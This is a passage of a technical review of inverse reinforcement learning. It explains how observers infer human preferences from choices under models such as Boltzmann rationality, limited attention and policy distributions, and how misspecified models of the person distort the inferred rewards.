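Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to the walker, and walking on to the café is equally likely to be worth 2 or 9, depending on what the café serves today. The walker could work out which by remembering the weekly menu. Without doing so, the walker expects 5.5 from the café and buys the doughnut. A walker who remembers the menu goes on to the café half the time and buys the doughnut otherwise, for an average of (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5. Remembering the menu is therefore worth up to 1.5. If the effort is as bad for the walker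 as losing 2, the best decision is to buy the doughnut without thinking about the menu, even on days when the café would have been worth 9.

Real decisions usually involve many possible thoughts, and the result of one affects whether the next is worthwhile, so deciding what to think about is itself a planning problem. Its states describe what the person has worked out so far, and its actions are to consider something else or to stop and act. Suppose there are ten facts, and the person has found each one favourable, found it unfavourable or not yet considered it. There are then 3^10 = 59,049 states. With 20 facts there are about 3.5 billion.

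An observer who inverts such a model has to solve this problem for every combination of candidate reward function and possible cost of thinking. Each time, the observer has to run both the planner and the second planner inside it. A modeller could save time by assuming that people consider only the benefit of the next thought, but that changes the model of the person and may change the behaviour it predicts.

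Resource rationality requires more computing from the observer but leaves fewer limits to specify by hand. It can predict that people will look further ahead when more is at stake, without a separate parameter for every situation.

### People who are still learning what they like

So far, the walker has known how much they value doughnuts and café meals. A newcomer to the street might try doughnuts for a week before learning that they prefer the café. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each one.

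Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average gap between what the person gets and what the best option would have given shrinks towards zero. The observer can then treat the person's latest choice as the favourite, which takes almost no computation. They prove that the total loss from doing so is at most one unit more than the bound on the learner's own loss, where one unit is the largest possible difference between two options.

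They also prove that an observer can't be sure of learning anything more detailed about this kind of learner. Someone who buys a doughnut on the first day and every day afterwards may like everything equally or like only doughnuts. The observer couldn't find out which by watching for more days or using a faster computer.

The observer can learn more if the person's estimates of the rewards approach the truth and their choices stay noisy, with better options more likely but never certain. The person then still chooses less-preferred options sometimes, and the observer can infer from the frequencies how much less the person likes them. The observer estimates the rewards by taking logarithms of the choice frequencies. If the person's total error grows in proportion to the square root of time, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the observer's average error falls over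 time. This guarantee is weaker when some options are rarely chosen, and is about ten times weaker for an option that gets one choice in a hundred than for one that gets one in ten.

This method takes little computation because it makes strong assumptions about the learner. The observer must know how noisy the choices are, and the learner's estimates must become accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say this model doesn't capture human bounded rationality, and they leave boundedly rational learners for future work.

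### Inferring preferences and attention together

In the *limited-attention* model from economics, a person choosing from a menu notices only some of the options and picks the best of those. An *attention filter* specifies which options the person notices on each menu. Removing an option the person overlooked must not change which options they notice.

This example is adapted from *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026). A person choosing lunch picks the café over doughnuts, doughnuts over noodles, and noodles over the café. When all three are available, they pick the café. No ranking explains these choices, because the first three form a cycle. One explanation is that the person likes the café best and noodles least, but overlooks the café when noodles are the only alternative.

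A related model assumes that people overlook more on longer menus, so if they notice an option on a long menu, they also notice it on a shorter one. Under this model, the person may like doughnuts best and the café least, but notice only the café whenever both are available. The same four choices could therefore mean that the café is the person's favourite or their least favourite.

Testing every explanation of a person's choices quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways and form 11 menus of two or more. The person may notice any of three combinations of options on a menu of two, seven on a menu of three and 15 on a menu of four. A filter specifies which combination they notice on each menu. Akgün and Gerasimou calculate that four options allow 630,118,440 pairs of rankings and filters, and that five allow about 5 × 10^22.

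They avoid most of this work with *constraint programming*. The researcher writes down the conditions that a solution must satisfy, and a general-purpose solver searches for solutions. It tries a value for one unknown, works out what this implies for the others and backtracks as soon as it finds a contradiction. For example, suppose the solver tries a ranking with the café above noodles. If the person chose noodles when both were on the menu, they must have overlooked the café, so the solver can discard every filter in which they noticed it on that menu.

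Akgün and Gerasimou applied this to choices made by two groups of members of a knitting website, the first choosing between four dresses and the second between five ponchos. A simple ranking explained the choices of 195 of the 277 people in the first group and 169 of the 336 in the second. The limited-attention model explained the choices of 75 of the remaining 82 people in the first group and all of the remaining 167 in the second. The computations took a few hours on an ordinary laptop.

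The good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because limited attention can also explain many sets of random choices. Often, thousands of combinations of preferences and attention fitted the same person's choices between dresses, and hundreds of thousands fitted the choices between ponchos. The researchers discard an explanation if there is another with the same preference ranking in which the person notices more options. Several explanations usually remain. Constraint programming makes it practical to list them, but choosing between them requires further assumptions or other evidence.

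### When the likelihood has no formula

Many models of human thinking have no usable formula for the likelihood. The modeller has only a *simulator*, a program that takes a set of parameters and produces behaviour, with random lapses and errors.

*Approximate Bayesian computation* is one way to infer the parameters from simulations alone. As *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016) explains, the algorithm draws parameters from the prior and simulates behaviour with them. It keeps the parameters if the simulated behaviour is close enough to the data, and the kept parameters approximate the posterior. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) applies this approach to models of how people use computers.

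Suppose the walker stops for a doughnut on 12 of 20 trips. There are about a million possible sequences of stops and passes over 20 trips, so few simulations will reproduce the exact sequence. The observer might instead accept any simulation with 11 to 13 stops. If one in 50 simulations meets this criterion, collecting 1,000 accepted sets of parameters takes 50,000 simulations, or a million simulated trips. Comparing only the number of stops also discards their order, so the observer can't tell a walker who gradually learned to avoid the shop from one who stopped at random.

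van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, describe a method that uses the whole record. For each observed action, the observer simulates the person's response to the same situation until the simulation produces that action. An action with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so one with a probability of 0.01 takes about 100. If the match comes on attempt number K, the estimate of the logarithm of p is

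−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or zero if the first attempt matches. A match on the third attempt, for example, gives −1.5. These estimates are correct on average, and the observer adds them up over all the actions.

The more obvious way to estimate an action's probability is to run a fixed number of simulations and count how many produce that action. But if the true probability is 0.01, 100 simulations will produce no match about 37% of the time. The estimate is then zero, so a single unusual action rules out the hypothesis. Adjusting the formula can avoid zeros, but some bias remains. Van Opheusden and colleagues show that this bias can be large enough to make the worse of two models look better.

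Waiting for a match also limits long runs of simulations to the improbable answers that need them. In one of their examples, someone makes 500 simple visual judgements and occasionally answers without paying attention. Ordinary answers need only one or two simulations each, while a careless error with a probability of 0.005 needs about 200. With five such errors, the whole record takes at most about 2,000 simulations, compared with 100,000 if every judgement were given 200.

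Finding the likelihood of a single hypothesis this way takes about 80 simulations for a path of 20 actions, each with a probability of one in four. Testing the million combinations of rewards and cognitive parameters from the start of this section would take about 80 million simulations, some of which may involve a lot of planning. Optimisation algorithms can reduce this number by testing only promising combinations.

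The method also requires the observer to simulate the next action given everything the person has done so far. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that this may be impractical for models with hidden states that change over time, and people's plans and memories are such states. If the observer can only simulate whole paths from the beginning, matching all 20 actions at once takes about 4^20 attempts, or roughly a trillion.

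### Building and checking the model

Programming a bias can be quite easy. Evans and colleagues express a simplified version of their naive planner in about twenty lines of code and leave the inference to a general-purpose program. Deciding which biases to include is harder. Evans and colleagues aim to capture a range of people's systematic errors "while maintaining tractability". The slides that accompany their paper list forgetting and limited computational ability among these errors, while the model in the paper covers false beliefs and temptation.

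Researchers can find out what a model of human decisions is missing by comparing it with something that predicts those decisions better. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* does this for a two-player board game. The researchers began with a model in which players search ahead, drop weak moves and sometimes overlook features of the board. They compared its predictions with a neural network's, used the differences to suggest new mechanisms, and tested whether adding them improved the model. The network helps show where the model goes wrong, but a person still has to think of an explanation and write it into the model.

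Each addition also needs testing. Alanqary and colleagues removed each kind of mistake from their model in turn to see whether it was necessary, and checked that the results didn't depend on one particular choice of parameters. Three optional mechanisms give eight possible versions of a model, and ten give 1,024. Fitting each version requires repeating the inference.

Games suit this work because the rules define what counts as winning, which gives researchers a known goal to check a model's inferences against. Everyday decisions have no such defined goal, so to check what a model infers about the smoker who wants to quit, researchers would need evidence other than the smoking, such as what the person says about it.

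## What does Boltzmann rationality save, and what does it leave out?

Most systems that infer values from behaviour don't model temptation, memory or limited planning in detail. They put all human error into one formula. *Boltzmann rationality* assumes that a person chooses option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β v(a)) / Σ exp(β v(b))

where v(a) is what the option is worth to the person, and the sum runs over every option b that the person could have chosen. The options may be single actions, valued by Q, or whole paths, valued by their total reward. The parameter beta (β) sets how reliably the person picks the better options. At zero, all options are equally likely, and as beta grows the best option's probability approaches one. The sampler that Ramachandran and Amir built uses this rule, with α in place of β.

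In the first version of the doughnut example, stopping at the shop is worth 6 to the walker and going on to the café is worth 7. The walker stops on 27% of trips with a beta of 1, and on fewer than 1% with a beta of 5.

The meaning of beta depends on the scale of the rewards. If the observer rescales values of 6 and 7 to 60 and 70 and divides beta by ten, every choice probability stays the same. Choices therefore give evidence only about the product of beta and the difference in value, and the observer needs another source of information about one of them to work out the other.

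### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight, and that people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total. The odds between two options then don't depend on what else is available. Suppose the odds also stay the same when every option improves by the same amount, so that a free coffee at both the café and the doughnut shop doesn't affect where the walker eats. The only smooth weights with this property are exponentials, which gives the formula above.

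Another justification uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a set of probabilities is. Ziebart and colleagues brought the idea to IRL in 2008 by finding the highest-entropy distribution over paths that matched the demonstrations on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a version based on Herbert Simon's proposal that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that the person's average reward falls short of the best possible by ε. Of all the distributions over choices with that average, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, and each ε corresponds to exactly one beta. For the walker, a shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to a beta of 1, and a shortfall of 0.5 to random choice.

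The paper concludes that settling for good enough and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, but its derivation doesn't support so strong a claim. A walker who buys a doughnut on exactly every fourth trip falls short by 0.25 on average, and so does one who stops at random on a quarter of trips. Maximum entropy selects random stopping because it requires the fewest assumptions, which is not evidence that people behave that way.

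The formula also follows from a trade-off between the value of a choice and the effort of making it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, use this derivation in a model of how people respond to an assistant's suggestions. Let q(a) be the probability that the person would choose option a by default, without thinking. The person picks new probabilities p(a) to maximise

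Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/κ) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The first sum is the average value of the choice. The second is an information cost, which grows as p moves away from the default, and a larger κ makes that cost matter less. Because the probabilities must add up to one, we add a multiplier λ for that requirement and set the derivative for each p(a) to zero:

U(a) − (1/κ)(log(p(a)/q(a)) + 1) − λ = 0

Rearranging this shows that log(p(a)/q(a)) equals κU(a) plus a constant, so

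p(a) ∝ q(a) exp(κ U(a))

If every option is equally likely by default, q cancels out and this is Boltzmann rationality with κ as beta.

But the default can make a large difference. Suppose the walker would stop for a doughnut 80% of the time without thinking. With κ at 1 and the same values of 6 and 7, they still stop on about 60% of trips. An observer who uses the ordinary formula without q will wrongly conclude that the walker prefers doughnuts.

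### The saving in computation

Once the observer knows the values of the options, turning them into probabilities takes one exponential per option, with no future selves or sequences of lapses to simulate. In the previous section, unknown patience, foresight and attention raised the number of planner runs from 1,000 to a million. With Boltzmann rationality, 1,000 runs can be enough even if beta is unknown. If the observer calculates Q assuming perfect choices from the next step onwards, as Ramachandran and Amir do, the same action values work for every beta. If the observer instead assumes the person will keep making errors, the values depend on beta, and trying ten betas takes 10,000 runs.

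The formula also makes it easier to search for a good reward function. With an infinite beta, the chosen option has to be at least as good as all the others, so a single slip can rule out the person's true reward function. With a finite beta, every option has some probability, and a small change in the rewards produces a small change in the likelihood. If the walker stops for a doughnut, the logarithm of the likelihood rises at a rate of β(1 − P) as the doughnut's value increases, where P is the modelled probability of stopping. If P is 0.27 and beta is 1, the rate is 0.73. Surprising choices therefore change the estimate most, and an algorithm can follow these slopes towards a better fit instead of trying reward functions at random.

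Boltzmann rationality still needs a planner to compute the value of each option. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that solving for the best behaviour accounts for most of the computation in their method, as in any IRL method.

The sum in the formula's denominator can also be hard to compute. If the options are whole paths, it has a term for every path the person could have taken. In a world with few enough states, dynamic programming can still compute the total. That isn't possible for a robot arm, which can move in infinitely many ways. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies an arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and estimates the total by importance sampling. This means drawing a limited number of paths and giving more weight to the kinds that the sampling method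 rarely draws. Other researchers approximate the sum using only paths close to the one the person demonstrated. This is fast, but it can miss a completely different route the person could have taken.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* shows that the same formula can interpret many kinds of human input. The modeller has to specify which options the person was choosing from and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. The formula then gives the likelihood of the person's choice.

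When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the paths they could have shown. When a person pushes a robot arm off its course, the options are all the pushes they could have given at that moment. Each push stands for a new path that passes through the corrected position, with the rest of the original path bent smoothly to meet it. When a person switches the robot off, the only two options are switching it off, which means the robot stays where it is, and leaving it on, which means it carries on.

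A comparison is the simplest case. If a person chooses between two paths with rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability of choosing the first is

exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr₁) gives

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is now standard in preference learning. The choice probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. The sum has two terms, and because both paths are already given, the observer can score them without running a planner.

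An observer can combine several kinds of input by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate beta for each kind. This assumes that the inputs are independent once the reward function is fixed, and that the observer has the right list of options. If the walker doesn't know about a side street but the observer includes it among the options, the observer will treat the walker's failure to use it as evidence that the walker dislikes it.

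### Habits and temptations

Boltzmann rationality assumes that errors are independent and that better options are always more likely. Suppose the walker stops for a doughnut on 70% of trips and regrets it every time. With a beta of 1, the difference in value that explains this is

log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

so the observer concludes that a doughnut is worth 0.85 points more to the walker than going on to the café. The walker's regret isn't a choice between the two, so it doesn't enter the calculation.

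More data makes the observer more confident in this conclusion. After 20 trips, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.8, which leaves some doubt about which option the walker prefers. After 1,000 trips, it runs from 0.71 to 0.98. Changing beta doesn't correct the ranking either. A beta of 2 halves the estimate and a beta of 0.5 doubles it, but the doughnut ranks higher under any positive beta. Only a negative beta reverses the order, and it describes someone who tends to choose whatever is worse for them.

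Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting beta vary with the state. The walker could then choose carefully on most of the street and carelessly at the doughnut shop's door. This adds realism for little extra computation, but it can't represent this walker's temptation. The worse of two options has a probability of at most one half, even when beta is zero, and this walker takes it 70% of the time.

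The formula also leaves out how hard a decision is. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that the probability of an action depends on its true value, not on the work needed to discover that value. Two equally long routes through a maze get the same probability, even if one is obvious and the other is hidden behind several turns.

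Boltzmann rationality also leaves out habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the observer knows the reward function, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. But if the observer is inferring it, the easiest explanation is that the person likes something about route A.

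Laidlaw and Dragan tested Boltzmann rationality on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The game's goal is clear, so they could take the reward function as given and measure only how well each model predicted the next action. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. Players repeated the same inefficient moves whenever they returned to the same situation, while the model kept predicting efficient ones.

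Part of this failure may come from the choice of beta. Laidlaw and Dragan set it to 10 instead of fitting it to the human players, because simulated players with a lower beta scored almost nothing in the game. A fitted beta could hardly have done worse than random guessing, since a beta of zero is random guessing. A model can also predict individual moves badly and still rank the possible goals correctly, so Laidlaw and Dragan go too far when they argue that inferring the correct reward from behaviour alone will be impossible if the model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known. But their result does show that a standard model of human error can fail even in a simple game where the players' goal is known.

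### The same option counted twice

Suppose the walker likes doughnuts and the café equally, so the formula gives each a probability of one half. The doughnut shop then opens a second door next to the first. If the observer lists the two doors as separate options, the formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third. The predicted share of trips that end in a doughnut rises from 50% to 67%, even though nothing about the walker has changed.

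The error also occurs when an observer infers values from choices. If the walker keeps dividing trips equally between the shop and the café, each shop door gets 25% of trips and the café gets 50%. With a beta of 1, the observer infers that the café is worth log 2, or about 0.69 points, more than a doughnut.

This follows from Luce's assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on the others. Economists call it the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which the model predicts that painting half the buses a new colour will attract car drivers. Bobu and colleagues raised it for robotics in 2020. It is hard to avoid in robotics because most paths have many near-duplicates. If a person can pass an obstacle in ten slightly different ways on the left and one on the right, all equally good, the formula predicts that people will go left 91% of the time.

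The default probabilities in the information-cost version can avoid this problem. If the observer gives each door a default of one quarter and the café one half, the prediction returns to an even split. But somebody has to decide which options count as the same, which is simple with two doors but much harder with thousands of paths that differ by varying amounts.

### Choosing a policy instead of an action

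Laidlaw and Dragan's 2022 paper offered a repair for the problem of habits. They applied the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single actions or paths:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. In this model, called the Boltzmann policy distribution, the person draws a policy once and then keeps to it. The observer starts with a prior over policies and updates it after each action. Someone who has taken route A for four days probably has a policy of taking route A, so the model predicts route A on the fifth day too.

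This also changes how much the observer should infer from repeated choices. Suppose the walker likes doughnuts and the café equally and buys ten doughnuts in a row. If these are ten independent choices, the run has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it seems to be strong evidence of a preference for doughnuts. If the walker picked one of the two places at the start and went there every time, the probability is 1 in 2.

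There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. The network takes the state of the game and 1,000 random numbers and returns a probability for each action. Each set of random numbers produces a different policy. The training rewards policies for scoring well and for being different from one another, and a second network estimates how varied they are. The researchers then drew 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained another network on these games to predict a player's next action from the actions so far. None of this training used human data.

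The researchers describe the computation as somewhat more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of it happens before the observer sees anyone play. In Overcooked, the method predicted people's actions nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people, and it adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes. The researchers also used it to train artificial teammates. When paired with a simulated human, these did better than teammates trained with Boltzmann rationality. To the researchers' surprise, giving these teammates a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, so the improvement probably didn't come from adapting to the partner's habits.

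Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference, which would take more computation, to future work. They trained the networks for one known reward function, so an observer with 1,000 candidate reward functions would have to repeat the training for each or find a way to train one network for all of them. The model still assumes that people tend to follow good policies. A walker who gives in to temptation on every trip looks like someone with a consistent policy of buying doughnuts, which is more probable for someone who likes doughnuts best.

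### How recent work sets beta

Researchers still use the exponential formula in 2026, but they obtain beta in different ways. Villin and colleagues assume they know beta. They study how to choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task so that the inferred rewards also work in other environments, and their main proofs require the expert to follow the formula exactly. If the assumed beta is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour. Their experiments use simulated experts that follow the formula, so the results can't show how well it describes people.

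Merker and colleagues use a separate beta for each feature of the task. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop, so beta is high for the cup's angle and low for its distance to the laptop. They use one high and one low value, which they tuned on simulated feedback.

In their model, each feature's beta multiplies the weight the person gives that feature. A person who doesn't care about the laptop therefore produces the same demonstrations as one who cares but wasn't paying attention. More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, so the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this improved the inferred reward function by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while new demonstrations without guidance made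 it worse by 0.018. Both changes are small. The researchers had told the participants which four things to care about, which gave them a correct answer to compare with.

Zhu and colleagues treat beta, which they write as κ, as one of several unknown facts about the user. Their assistant suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a program, and the user accepts or rejects each one. The probability of acceptance is

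1 / (1 + exp(−κ(ΔV − ρ g(d))))

where ΔV is how much the change would improve the work in the user's eyes, d is the size of the change, and g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to check. The parameter ρ sets how much that difficulty puts this user off. The term comes from the default probabilities in the information-cost derivation, on the assumption that people are more inclined to reject large changes without thinking. If an improvement is worth 2 points, the difficulty takes away 3 and κ is 1, the user accepts only 27% of the time. An observer using the Bradley–Terry rule would infer that the user thinks the change makes the work worse.

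The assistant can learn about ρ by suggesting changes of different sizes. Very small changes reveal little because everyone can check them easily, and very large ones reveal little because users reject them almost regardless of ρ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the user will probably reject a suggestion of the most informative size. They have tested the assistant only on simulated users.

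## What happens when the model of the person is wrong, and would more computing power help?

Every planner described so far leaves something out. Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about how much such errors in the model of the person distort the inferred values.

### Misread actions, information and plans

In a 2017 essay on misspecification in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways an observer can misread someone. The most basic is to be wrong about what the person can do. An observer who thinks a locked gate is open will conclude that the walker dislikes the shortcut through it. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. In one of their examples, an algorithm learns from a video of two pilots, one of whom hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. If software labels the blow as an ordinary action, the algorithm will treat it as evidence of the pilot's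 values. The algorithm can't correct this mistake because it never observes what went on in the pilot's mind.

An observer who is wrong about what a person knows or remembers can also infer the wrong values. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. An observer whose model leaves out forgetting may conclude that a person who keeps resetting their passwords enjoys doing so.

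Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point by doing the work, and finishing earns a reward of unknown size that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

They interpreted Alice's choices with two models. The first assumes optimal choices plus an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, this model gives a very high probability that finishing is worth less than 1 point to her, which would mean she doesn't care enough to do the work. When she does it, the estimate returns almost to where it started, because the model now attributes all her choices to noise. The second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and it never gives this conclusion a probability close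 to 1. For most of the nine days, then, extra evidence made the first model's answer worse.

Good predictions don't guarantee that the inferred values are right. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal and a few small mistakes about how the work leads to it could easily do worse, so an algorithm that selects for predictive accuracy would choose the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that in real life the details of how someone works would reveal the goal. They reply that researchers once expected language models based on grammar to beat simpler ones that ignored it, but the simpler ones predicted text better.

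Records of behaviour also have systematic gaps. An online service may log most of a student's reading but not the exam the student was preparing for. Such gaps can bias even a simple comparison. Suppose the walker visits the doughnut shop and the café equally often, and always pays by card for doughnuts but pays cash for half the café meals. An observer who sees only card payments will count two trips to the doughnut shop for every trip to the café. Using the Boltzmann formula, the observer will infer a preference for doughnuts, and a longer record will only make the observer more certain of it.

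### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the assumed model of the person are harmless. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and so knows the person's policy exactly. The observer then looks for a reward function that would produce this policy if the assumed model were correct. An error is harmless if the reward function found this way always has the same best policies as the true one. A stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

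A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error, even by the looser standard. Boltzmann rationality does much better: it correctly identifies the best policies whenever the real person takes every action some of the time and takes the best action most often. The noise doesn't have to follow the exponential formula, so an observer can get the walker's preference right as long as a café lover passes the doughnut shop more often than not. The walker who stops on 70% of trips and regrets it every time doesn't meet this condition.

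By the stricter standard, Boltzmann rationality is robust only to a wrong beta, which changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not the order of the policies. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for maximum causal entropy, a related model in which people earn a bonus for being unpredictable. That model is robust only to a wrong bonus size.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate find this surprising, because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and may be unable to find out which value a person uses. The error matters because an observer can move rewards from one step to another without changing the predicted behaviour, and the amounts that cancel out depend on γ.

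Suppose the walker's discount factor γ is 0.9 per step and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer finds a reward function that fits, then adds 89 points for reaching a certain corner and subtracts 100 for leaving it in any direction. Under the observer's γ, these changes cancel out, since 89 − 0.89 × 100 = 0, so the new reward function fits just as well. Under the walker's real γ, they add up to 89 − 0.9 × 100 = −1, so the new reward function undervalues any route through the corner by one point. With changes of 89,000 and 100,000 points, it would undervalue the route by 1,000 points, and the observer would still have no reason to reject it based on the walker's behaviour.

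A wrong belief about how the world works causes the same kind of problem. Suppose a floor is slippery, so someone who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempt, and if moves to the left have the opposite scores, both lead to the same behaviour. On a firm floor, where someone who tries to go right always moves straight right, the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

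This makes it hard to use inferred rewards in new circumstances, which is a main reason for inferring them. Skalse and Abate show that even if the model of the person is correct, none of the standard models can guarantee finding the best policy once γ or the transition probabilities change.

### How large the errors can be

In 2023 Skalse and Abate treated a reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not, and they presumed that a small mistake about γ would cause only a small error. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they instead measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove any differences that don't affect how the functions rank policies, such as the points that cancel out at the corner. They then rescale both functions to the same size and take half of the remaining distance.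 The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5, which means that they are nearly unrelated.

If γ or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models provably can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The person's observed policy may also contain small errors, which could come from limited data or a slightly wrong model. In that case, no model in which small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in behaviour can guarantee any distance below 1. Boltzmann rationality is one of these models.

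Two walkers who are almost indifferent can behave nearly identically but rank the options in opposite orders. With a beta of 1, someone who prefers the café by 0.01 points stops for a doughnut on 49.75% of trips, and someone who prefers doughnuts by 0.01 points stops on 50.25%. Because their rankings are opposite, the distance between their reward functions is 1. It would take more than 150,000 trips to tell reliably which side of 50% a walker is on.

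Skalse and Abate agree that this example isn't very worrying by itself, because few people have rewards so close to zero. But they prove that requiring larger rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that nearly cancel out, like those at the corner, and still give almost no reason to prefer one policy to another.

These are worst cases, and one kind could do much more harm than the other. Confusing two nearly indifferent walkers would lose either of them only 0.01 points, and it counts as a worst case because the distance measure ignores how much a person cares. A wrong γ could do much more harm, because an assistant might send a hungry walker far out of their way to avoid a corner. But the observer would first have to choose a reward function with enormous, nearly cancelling numbers over a simpler one that fits equally well, and a sensible prior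 would make this unlikely. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but the observer then has to make sure that the true one is still included.

### When better models do give better answers

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a more optimistic result. It studies an observer who describes the reward function with numerical parameters and picks the values that make the observed actions most probable. It measures the error in the model of the person with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between a choice's real probability and its probability in the model, averaged over the person's choices.

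The first result is that a model of the person can be almost right and still lead the observer to badly wrong reward parameters. This can happen with any model and any data if actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. The proof constructs a person whose action probabilities differ drastically from the model's, but only at exactly the actions in the data, so the overall difference can be as small as one likes. Such a person might turn the wheel by exactly 12.31 degrees but almost never by 12.30 or 12.32, which isn't how people drive.

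Their second result gives a limit on the error:

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again.

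Suppose the café is worth 1.1 points more to the walker than a doughnut. With a beta of 1, Boltzmann rationality predicts that the walker will stop for a doughnut on 25% of trips, but this walker stops on 30%. The KL divergence is about 0.0064. If the observer knows that the difference in value is at most 1.1 points, c is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the squared error is at most 0.068, so the error is at most about 0.26 points. The actual error is slightly smaller, about 0.25 points, because the observer infers a difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, instead of 1.1.

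The limit is less useful if the observer starts out knowing less. If the difference could be as large as 5 points, c falls to about 0.0066 and the same divergence allows an error of 1.4 points. If the difference has no maximum, c can be arbitrarily close to zero and the error has no guaranteed limit, even though the walker has only two options.

Hong and colleagues also show that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in γ or in the assumptions about how the world works. This bound can be loose too. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 point, and a γ of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the bound is about 3.6, more than 500 times the divergence in the walker example.

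Researchers tested whether the error in the inferred value stays small in practice. The first experiments used three small grid worlds in which a simulated person could reach a distant goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer stop worth 1 point. Every move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error rose gradually as the bias became stronger.

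The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position by watching simulated players who either misjudged the engines' power or hadn't finished learning the game.

The last experiment used recordings of 10 people playing the game. A neural network trained to imitate the recordings was treated as the real human policy. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model of the player started as nearly optimal play and was then mixed with more and more of the human policy. As the model became more accurate, so did the inferred position of the pad.

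These results are encouraging, but the tasks each had a single unknown number and were much simpler than inferring someone's values. In the human experiment, the researchers also improved the model by moving it straight towards the right answer, which is possible only if one already knows it. Someone who adds temptation to a model that also lacks forgetting can't be sure of moving the model in the right direction.

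### Which assumptions separate the two results

The two papers seem to contradict each other, but they make different assumptions and measure different things.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions that fit the behaviour | Exactly one | Often many |
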